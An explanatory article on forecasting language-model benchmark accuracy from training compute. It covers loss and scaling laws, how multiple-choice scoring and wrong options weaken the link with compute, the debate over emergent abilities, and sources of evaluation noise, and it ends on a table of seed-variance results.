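# Why benchmark accuracy is hard to forecast from training compute, and why loss on correct answers is used as a proxy

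## How benchmark accuracy is computed and forecast from compute

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions in a fixed test that a language model answers correctly. Developers publish it with most new models, and they want to forecast it because a large training run is usually too expensive to repeat. The common method is to train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results, and extrapolate it to the large model. This works well for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, but much less well for accuracy.

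Even within a single family of models, loss can be easier to forecast than accuracy. The Marin team trained its openly published Delphi suite with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ arithmetic operations. The model card for one member of the suite, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, reports that Marin forecast the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than training that model took. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used the same suite to forecast accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The largest model scored 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the accuracies of models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations gave a forecast 13 percentage points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

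Developers want these forecasts to help them choose training data and model designs before committing to a run. Safety teams want to know at what scale a dangerous capability is likely to appear. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) also lists economists and governments, who have to consider regulation, taxation and economic effects. A forecast of loss is of limited use to any of these groups because nobody has a good way to convert loss into jobs affected or harm done.

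### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (128,256 of them in the Delphi models). Given some text, it assigns every token a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for", where the token "all" has a probability of 0.44. After "all" is added to the text, "the" has a probability of 0.77. To generate text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. To score existing text, we multiply the probabilities the model gives each token after the text before it, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

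Over a long text such products become tiny, so researchers use logarithms. The negative log-likelihood of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.82 for a probability of 0.44, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The negative log-likelihood of a sequence is the sum of the values for its tokens, so "all the" scores 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08. Validation loss is the average over every token in text that the developers kept out of training. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports losses on a collection of 18,523 documents from web pages, books, Reddit, program code, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

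An average per token is a poor basis for comparing models that cut text up differently, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for the programs that do the cutting, gives the usual remedy:

bits per byte = total negative log-likelihood / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

Dividing by ln 2 converts the unit to bits. The number of bytes is the same however a model splits the text into tokens. Including its two spaces, "all the" is eight bytes long and scores about 0.195 bits per byte.

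Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into training. The standard estimate is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. Each token's forward pass through the model costs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs twice as much again. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give the figures for one mid-sized model with 6.89 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion tokens:

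C = 6 × (6.89 × 10⁹) × (3.95 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶, some 3,000 times more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the estimate of C with a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%. C doesn't show how a developer divided the budget between model size and data. A small model trained on a lot of data and a large model trained on little can have the same C but different losses.

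Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and described their losses with a formula that keeps the two ingredients apart:

L(N, D) = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it would remain even if training were perfect. B/D^b is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. Both extra terms are power laws, so multiplying N or D by ten always shrinks the corresponding term by the same factor.

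The constants are fitted to data, and the original estimates were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and traced the errors to rounding and a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their refitted values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these values, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of about 1.97. A model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data, and so a hundredth of the compute, has a predicted loss of about 2.17. Loss therefore changes slowly as well as smoothly with compute, and most of it is the constant E, which no amount of compute removes.

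### From probabilities to a mark of 0 or 1

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, illustrates the two ways of posing a multiple-choice question with an item from a school science test. The question is which material the Earth's core is mostly made of, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

In the answer-text format the model never sees the options side by side. The testing software puts the question, followed by "Answer:", in front of each option in turn and records the probability of that option's text. Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented, and the character counts include the space before the word, as OLMES prescribes):

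| Answer text | Probability | Log-probability | Log-probability per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| basalt | 0.06 | −2.81 | −0.40 |
| iron | 0.09 | −2.41 | −0.48 |
| magma | 0.05 | −3.00 | −0.50 |
| quartz | 0.01 | −4.61 | −0.66 |

The model scores 1 when the answers are ranked by raw probability, which puts iron first, but 0 when they are ranked by log-probability per character, which puts basalt first.

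Scores are corrected for length because each further token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one, so raw probability favours short answers. This hardly matters for single words, but it matters a good deal on a benchmark like HellaSwag, where the options are whole clauses that continue a scene. Gu and colleagues got the best scores on HellaSwag by dividing by the number of characters, while other testers divide by the number of tokens. Another correction divides an answer's probability by the probability of the same words after "Answer:" with no question in front, which helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase such as "whirlpool bath".

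Whichever correction is used, the mark depends only on which option scores highest. With the raw probabilities above, the probability of iron could rise from 0.01 to 0.05 and the mark would stay at 0, because basalt is at 0.06. At 0.07 the mark would become 1, and it would stay at 1 if the probability rose further to 0.90. Accuracy is the average of these marks over all the questions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this chain of scoring steps is a significant reason why accuracy is hard to forecast.

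To compute the loss on correct answers, the software uses only the row for iron in the same table and ignores those for basalt, magma and quartz. It divides 2.41 by ln 2 and by the five bytes of the answer to get 0.69 bits per byte, then averages this with the figures for other questions.

In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the software compares the probabilities the model gives the four letters as the next token, so the length of the answers no longer matters. But the model must connect each letter with the text beside it, a separate skill that small models tend to lack. Gu and colleagues tested 15 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, and the eight weakest scored near chance in the letter format but better than chance in the answer-text format. The strongest models did better with letters, with Llama3-70B scoring 93.7% in the letter format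 and 69.0% in the answer-text format. They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Its letter-format score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then overtook its answer-text score.

The shape of an accuracy curve depends in part on whether the tester scores answer texts or answer letters. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) shows this effect on ARC-Challenge with two models of nearly equal size. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% with answer texts and 25.9% with letters, while Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with answer texts and 72.4% with letters.

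Random guessing gets some questions right, so the baseline for accuracy is chance level rather than zero. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) defines chance level for questions with q options as 1/q, averaged over questions if q varies. Chance level is therefore 25% for the four-option MMLU, 20% for the five-option CommonsenseQA and 50% for yes-or-no questions. A model that always picks the most common label can score above chance without knowing the subject.

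In many benchmarks, the model writes an answer instead of choosing from options, and software checks it by comparing the final answer with a reference (exact match, common for mathematics) or by running the model's code against unit tests. Biderman and colleagues explain that multiple choice has been popular because people can phrase a correct answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising equivalent phrasings are themselves language models. Random guessing scores close to zero on benchmarks with free answers, since a random string of text almost never solves a problem. Scores still vary by chance, because a model that samples its tokens at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. To estimate the underlying accuracy on GSM8K, van Adrichem and colleagues sampled 64 answers to every problem from each training run.

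### Fitting small models and extrapolating to a large one

A forecaster first trains a ladder of small models with the same design and data mixture as the planned large one. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 of them, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each size with four amounts of data. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two models they wanted to predict. The forecaster then picks a family of curves, such as the formula for L(N, D), and uses a program to find the constants that bring the curve closest to the measured points. To extrapolate, the forecaster puts the large model's N and D, or its C, into the fitted formula.

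There are two main ways to forecast accuracy from training compute. A two-step forecast predicts a loss and then converts it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. A direct fit, as in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), relates accuracy to compute without predicting a loss first.

A curve that closely fits the small models may still forecast the large one badly. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) showed this in *Ambiguous Fits* for loss, which is easier to forecast than accuracy. On an artificial ladder, they found two curves that both fitted the data to within 1% of the best possible score. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. On four real ladders, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed by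 factors of 14 to 146. Because loss changes so slowly with compute, curves that predict similar losses can imply very different compute requirements.

Researchers judge a forecast by its error. Absolute error is the distance between the predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points. Relative error is that distance divided by the actual accuracy. The forecast for GSM8K that fell 13 points short of 25.9% had a relative error of 50%, but the same miss on a model scoring 80% would be a relative error of 16%. Both measures can make a poor forecast look good on a multiple-choice test. If the small models score 27% and the large one 31%, predicting no change gives an absolute error of only 4 points.

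Rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree on the order of their items. It is 1 when the orders agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if five models score 30, 34, 33, 41 and 52% in order of increasing compute, one neighbouring pair is out of order. Spearman's rank correlation, the most common version, is then 0.9 between compute and accuracy. The measure ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a forecast that is 20 points too high for every model can still have a rank correlation of 1 with the actual scores.

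### Sharp, noisy and irregular curves

People who call accuracy unpredictable may have any of several complaints in mind, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A curve is sharp when accuracy stays at the floor over a wide range of compute and then climbs steeply. Much of the literature calls such jumps emergent abilities. In the Delphi suite, for example, GSM8K accuracy stays at the floor until about 10²² FLOPs and reaches 25.9% at 10²³. A sharp curve may still be regular, but it is hard to forecast because the scores of models on the flat part give little indication of where the climb begins.

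Noise is the scatter of measured accuracy around the underlying curve. Bhagia and colleagues measured accuracy on the last ten saved versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which differ only by a little extra training. The standard deviation across those versions was 1.9 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 0.35 points on CommonsenseQA. Scatter as large as BoolQ's can hide the difference between two neighbouring models in a ladder, even where the underlying trend is a gentle slope.

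According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), accuracy improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on others still. A decline can be quite predictable, with a rank correlation between compute and accuracy close to −1, but a forecaster who assumes that every curve rises will get it wrong. Averaging over more questions or training runs reduces the noise in a curve, but it doesn't remove these differences between tasks.

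## The view that scoring steps weaken the link with compute

Testing software calculates accuracy from the same kind of probabilities used to calculate loss, so something in the calculation may explain why accuracy is harder to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose 2024 paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, examined each step of the calculation to find where the relationship with compute weakens. They attribute most of the weakening to the wrong options. A model's probability for the correct answer rises fairly steadily with compute, but its score also depends on the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers, which change much less steadily.

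### From the loss to the mark

Take one model and one multiple-choice question. Let p(correct) be the probability of the correct answer's text, out of everything the model could write after the question. The loss on that question is

loss = −ln p(correct)

Undoing the logarithm gives the probability back:

p(correct) = e^(−loss)

The software then ignores everything the model could have written except the listed options, and divides by their total:

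probability among the options = p(correct) / (sum of p over all the listed options)

Accuracy records only whether the correct answer comes out on top. An alternative is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting and keeps the probabilities:

Brier score = sum over the options of (y − q)²

Here q is an option's probability, normalized over the answer options, and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A perfect score is 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer gives the worst score, 2.

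These formulas leave out the corrections for length, which don't change the winner if all the options are equally long.

Suppose that a small model and a larger one give the options of a question the following probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| First wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Second wrong option | 0.005 | 0.005 |
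| Third wrong option | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Probability among the options | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is twice as likely to write the correct answer, so its loss is lower. But it is also five times as likely to write the first wrong option, so it gets the question wrong. If the probability of that option had stayed at 0.01, the correct answer's share of the probability among the options would have risen to 0.67, and the mark would still be 1.

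The logarithm of the odds makes the mechanism clearer. If W is the total probability of the wrong options, then

ln(odds of the correct answer) = ln p(correct) − ln W

In the example, ln p(correct) rises by 0.69 and ln W rises by 1.10, so the log-odds fall by 0.41. When both terms rise with compute, subtracting one from the other removes much of their shared trend and leaves the irregularities of both. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the two tended to rise together on several benchmarks, but for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

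### Correlations with compute, question by question

To measure how much each scoring step weakens the link with compute, Schaeffer and colleagues scored models from five families: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. In some cases they compared finished models of different sizes, such as the seven Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. In others they followed a single model through training, as with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model between 4 billion and 2.4 trillion tokens. They used twelve benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU, and analysed MMLU's 57 subjects separately.

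For each way of scoring, they calculated the correlation between compute and score on every question, across the models in a family. This gave them a distribution of correlations for each benchmark, with one value per question.

On ARC-Challenge, when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer, about 90% of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 in every model family. Turning log-probabilities into probabilities doesn't change Spearman's correlation, because the models stay in the same order. When the probability of the correct answer was divided by the total probability of the answer options, only about 40% of the questions were still above 0.75. The Brier score gave a similar share, and accuracy gave a lower one. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

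The claimed order therefore runs from log-probability, which correlates most closely with compute, through probability, probability among the options and the Brier score to accuracy, which correlates least. Schaeffer and colleagues summarised each distribution in four ways, including its mean and median, and counted how often the order held across benchmarks and model families. It held in at least 82.4% of cases for Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line. The figures were 85.6% for Spearman's and 90.4% for Kendall's, which counts the pairs of models that are in the same order when ranked by compute and by score.

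Part of the final drop, to accuracy, occurs because each answer is marked 0 or 1, which produces ties. If the model with the least compute gets a question wrong and seven larger ones get it right, the marks never fall as compute rises, but their Spearman correlation with compute is only 0.58 because seven of them are tied. If all eight models get the question right, the correlation is undefined because the marks don't vary. Ties can't explain the earlier fall from 90% to 40%, however, because the correct answer's probability among the options is continuous.

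The 90% figure may also be inflated, because some of the families include models that had barely begun training. The series for Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model starts at 2 million tokens. A model at that stage gives almost any English answer a tiny probability, so its loss on nearly every question is bound to fall with more training. But the figure was about as high for Cerebras-GPT, where every model had completed its training, so the early checkpoints account for at most a small part of the 90%.

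A more serious limitation is that the study measured correlations and didn't test forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that they had the scores of entire model families and did no backtesting, which would have meant hiding the largest models' scores and trying to predict them. Each correlation also rests on only 6 to 13 models or checkpoints. Their results show where a relationship weakens, but not how large a forecaster's error would be.

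### What the wrong options add

On a question with four options, the mark is always 1 if the correct answer has more than 0.5 of the probability assigned to the options. It is always 0 if the correct answer has less than 0.25, because some other option must then have more. Between those values, the mark depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. If the correct answer has 0.4, the mark is 1 when the three wrong options have 0.2 each, and 0 when one of them has 0.6. In this range, even an exact forecast of the correct answer's probability is not enough to predict the mark.

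*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024), which tested 56 models on MMLU, gives an unusually clear example of a strong wrong option. One physics question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² operations gave it an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the question left out "doesn't". A model that gets better at physics will therefore do worse on this question until it also learns to handle negation.

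The choice of wrong options can change a benchmark's results even when the models stay the same. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) varied the number of options for a fixed set of 30 target items. With four options, Gemini 3 Pro and EXAONE-4.0-32B scored almost the same, at 99.98% and 99.8%. With 100 options, drawn from easier levels of the test, Gemini scored 99.0% and EXAONE scored 71.4%. Some of EXAONE's drop may be due to the position of the correct answer in the longer list, since its scores depended on position more than those of the other models.

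The benchmark is meant to test whether a model can choose between right and wrong answers, so the wrong options should not be treated as mere interference. The probability of the correct answer can rise just because a model has become familiar with the subject's vocabulary. After a question about the Earth's core, a model trained on some geology will give higher probabilities to iron, basalt and magma alike. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options removes this general improvement, which may be one reason the correlation with compute weakens.

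Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, provide some evidence for this at the level of whole benchmarks. They trained models of 14 sizes on 25 different collections of text to test whether small models could predict which collections would give the most accurate models at 1 billion parameters. On five of ten benchmarks, the raw probability of the correct answer was a better guide at small sizes than accuracy or the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the options. But the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, did about as well. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how much text from the relevant field a model has seen.

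But once the small models' compute came within a factor of ten of the target, accuracy and the probability among the options tended to become better predictors than the raw probabilities, whose predictions sometimes got worse. By then, comparing the correct answer with wrong ones added information about which collections were better. Bhagia and colleagues nevertheless got larger errors on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, when they forecast accuracy through a loss that takes the wrong answers into account.

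### Why the Brier score doesn't repair the link

Using the Brier score instead of accuracy avoids the sudden jump from 0 to 1, but the wrong options still affect the result because the software calculates the score from the probabilities among the options. In the worked example, the Brier score worsens from 0.34 to 0.62 even though the loss on the correct answer improves.

The Brier score also can't be used to recover the correct answer's original probability, because that probability has already been divided by the total for all the options. Dividing 0.02 by a total of 0.04 gives 0.5, and so does dividing 0.4 by 0.8, but the loss is 3.91 in the first case and 0.92 in the second.

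The wrong options affect the Brier score a second time through their own squared terms. When the correct answer has probability 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, the score is 0.36 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.48. When a single wrong option has the remaining 0.6, the score is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Wu and Lo saw no reason to prefer one way of spreading probability over wrong answers to another, so they kept only the term for the correct answer, (1 − q)², and reversed its sign. This removes only the second effect. In the earlier worked example, the squared term still rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

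A smooth improvement in the Brier score may not reflect any gain in knowledge. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625 = 0.75. A model that puts all its confidence in one option at random scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. Moving from confident random guesses to uniform probabilities therefore halves the Brier score but leaves accuracy at 25%. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, saw something like this on MMLU and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval. The Brier score fell while accuracy was still at chance, but in that phase it never dropped below 0.75, the score for uniform guessing.

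### Whether the shifts average out

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that irregularities in single questions don't cancel out in the averages developers publish, even over hundreds or thousands of questions. They attribute this to a nonlinearity in scoring, since a shift of probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only if one of them was close enough to compete with the correct answer. The lack of cancellation would help to explain why whole benchmarks are hard to predict.

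The argument is right that average probabilities don't determine average accuracy. If a model assigns the correct answer 0.4 of the probability among the options on every question, its accuracy can be 100% or 0%, depending on how the other 0.6 is split among the wrong options. To calculate accuracy, a forecaster needs each option's probability on each question.

But it doesn't follow that the average must be irregular. The marks are just zeros and ones, and the average of many independent marks settles down however nonlinear the rule that produced them. What matters is whether questions shift together. Suppose each mark departs from its trend with a standard deviation of s, and the departures on any two questions have a correlation of r. With n questions, the standard deviation of the benchmark average is

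s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

For s = 0.5, which is about right for questions that a model has an even chance of answering correctly, the scatter of the average in percentage points is:

| Number of questions | Independent shifts (r = 0) | Slightly shared shifts (r = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Adding questions reduces the effect of independent shifts on benchmark accuracy, but not the effect of shifts that questions share. Even a correlation of 0.01 between questions leaves a shift of about 5 points, however many questions are added.

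A weak correlation on single questions is therefore weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole. Suppose eight models of increasing size have chances of answering any given question correctly that rise from 40% to 54% in steps of two points, and each answer is independent of the others. The correlation between a model's rank in size and its score is only about 0.09 on a typical question, but about 0.99 for the average over 10,000 questions.

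Averaging over many questions can smooth out these irregularities on real benchmarks. Du and colleagues followed three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, through training and compared their benchmark scores with their training loss. The Spearman correlation was −0.996 on HellaSwag and −0.978 on WinoGrande (negative because accuracy rises as loss falls). Schaeffer and colleagues had found that the scoring steps weakened the link with compute on both benchmarks when they looked at single questions. The two studies used different models, and Du and colleagues measured against loss instead of compute, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the high correlations are hard to reconcile with the idea that the irregularities survive averaging in general. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* also reports smooth curves for accuracy against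 compute.

On MMLU the correlation was weaker, at −0.804, partly because scores stayed at chance until the loss had fallen far enough. MMLU also provides good evidence that scores on many questions can shift together. Wu and Lo sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As compute increased, scores on the harder questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easier ones rose, fell and rose again. For a while these changes roughly offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups were improving, when it climbed steeply. Some of this pattern may come from the method, because Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the scores of the same smaller models whose curves they then drew. A question on which those models happened to do well would count as easy, and later models would tend to do less well on it.

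Answer format is another possible cause of shared shifts. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a language model with half a billion parameters and reset its last layers to random values 80 times. They then trained each version further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When a tenth of the mixture was MMLU, the versions fell into two clusters. One scored near 0% because those models failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. Learning the format therefore raised scores across the whole benchmark at once. Resetting part of a trained model is artificial, though, and ordinary training runs may not split so cleanly.

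Some shifts shared across questions cancel out because of how a test is built. If a model's preference moves from letter A to B on every question, it gains accuracy where B is correct and loses accuracy where A is. Du and colleagues found that the correct answers in MMLU are spread evenly over the four letters, so the gains and losses should be about equal for a model that is only guessing.

Schaeffer and colleagues hope forecasters can predict when the mark on a question will change by fitting a separate curve for each wrong option. They leave open whether such curves can be extrapolated accurately. If the shifts are mostly independent, forecasting an average may not require these curves. If the shifts are mostly shared, identifying the common cause, such as negation or the answer format, may be more useful.

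### Sharp curves without wrong options

Accuracy can also jump on tests that aren't multiple choice. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict such abilities. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric.

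Their main example is exact match, where an answer counts only if every token is correct. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law with model size. The probability p of getting a token right then rises smoothly towards 1. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of getting all L tokens right is

accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of five tokens this gives:

| Probability of each correct token | Exact match on five tokens | Expected number of wrong tokens |
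|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The first and last columns change in equal steps, but most of the rise in exact match comes at the end. The last column is approximately the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors aren't independent. If errors tend to occur together, as when a mistake in carrying a digit makes the next digit wrong too, exact match will be higher than the formula gives.

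Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that gives each token of a correct five-token answer a probability of 0.3 has an expected accuracy of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. On a test of 100 such problems, it has a 78% chance of getting none right, and a researcher may conclude that it lacks the ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this account on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test problems, and on this larger set even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

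"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks scored with about 40 metrics. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier survey had found in BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score. About ten model families give nearly 90,000 combinations of task, metric and family, so a few jumps could appear by chance.

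"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes an experiment that produced jumps on purpose. It trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the experiment counted only the images with error below a fixed cutoff, an ability appeared to emerge suddenly.

This problem is different from the one with wrong options, and in principle easier. Exact match depends on p alone (as long as the formula holds), so a forecaster could measure p on small models, extrapolate it and raise it to the fifth power. The result would be sensitive to error, since a forecast for p of 0.88 or 0.92 instead of 0.90 would give 53% or 66% instead of 59%. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the correct answer isn't enough to determine the mark, which also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This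 also explains how the Brier score could smooth LaMDA's curves in 2023 but fail to restore the correlation with compute a year later, since a curve without jumps can still be only loosely related to compute.

Some jumps remain after a change of metric. Du and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and C-Eval, like accuracy, stayed flat at first and began to rise at about the same training loss. Wu and Lo's version of the Brier score gave a smooth curve on a set of Persian questions but still rose sharply on MMLU and a set of arithmetic problems. Zhao and colleagues found that their two clusters of models remained distinct when they used a continuous loss instead of accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not others.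 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had themselves said they weren't ruling out genuine emergent abilities.

A smoother metric may also be less useful. If the correct sum is 8,412, a metric that counts digit edits gives 8,413 and 1,412 the same score, since each is one edit away, although the second is off by 7,000. Someone who needs the right total can't use either answer, so exact match is the relevant measure for them, even if its curve is less smooth.

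## The view that the tests and training runs are noisy

Some of the irregularity in accuracy curves comes from chance rather than from compute or the wrong answer options. The score would change if a developer repeated the training run with a different random seed or tested the model on a different set of equally good questions.

The scatter has several sources, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another:

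| Source | What changes | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite test | Which questions the benchmark contains | More questions |
| Random seed | The random values the parameters start from | More training runs |
| Data order | The order in which the model sees its training text | More training runs |
| Checkpoint | Which saved version from late in training the tester scores | Averaging several versions |
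| Prompt format | The wording and layout around each question | The same prompt for every model |
| Sampling of answers | The random choice of tokens when a model writes an answer | Averaging several answers per question |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the noise in evaluation results into two parts. Data noise comes from the choice of questions in the test. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question because of sampling, the prompt or the training run. The total variance is the sum of the two variances.

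Data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions, need not make a forecast less accurate. The small models and the large one answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores. This noise does matter when someone treats the score as a measure of a wider ability, such as skill at programming.

### The error from a finite test

Suppose a model would correctly answer a share p of all the questions that could have been on a test. Its mark on a random question is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of

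(1 − p)² × p + p² × (1 − p) = p(1 − p)

Averaging N independent marks divides the variance by N. The standard deviation of the score, known as its standard error, is therefore √(p(1 − p)/N). With enough questions the score roughly follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. This gives the 95% interval:

score ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, has 164 questions, and HellaSwag has 10,042. For a model that scores 50%, the intervals are:

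HumanEval: 1.96 × √(0.25/164) = 0.077, or ±7.7 points

HellaSwag: 1.96 × √(0.25/10,042) = 0.0098, or ±1.0 point

HellaSwag has 61 times as many questions as HumanEval, but its confidence interval is only about eight times narrower. The interval also depends on the score, and shrinks to ±5.0 points for a score of 12% on HumanEval.

A comparison of two models has to allow for the error in both scores. On HumanEval, two models that score around 50% would need to differ by about 11 points before a standard test counted the gap as significant. But if both models find the same questions hard, much of the error cancels:

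variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Wang estimates that comparing the models question by question reduces the necessary gap to about 8 points, and that also averaging many sampled answers reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

### Ten training runs with different seeds

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues made an early measurement of seed noise in fairly large models. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed for the starting parameters. They saved each model at 21 points in training and tested all 210 checkpoints on 13 benchmarks.

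They also measured how steadily each score improved. Their measure, monotonicity, is Kendall's rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and the order of their scores. The table gives some of their results. For the last column, they replaced accuracy with a continuous score. For multiple-choice questions, this score is based on the probability of an answer, and for written answers it is based on the loss on the correct answer.

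| Benchmark | Questions | Final accuracy (%) | Seed noise (points) | 95% interval (points) | Monotonicity, accuracy | Monotonicity, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | ±0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | ±2.74 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | ±8.30 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | ±3.98 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
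| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | ±0.87 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| AGIEval | 2,546 | 23.4 | 0.77 | ±1.63 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| MMLU, letter format | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | ±0.72 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| MMLU, answer-text format | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | ±0.79 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

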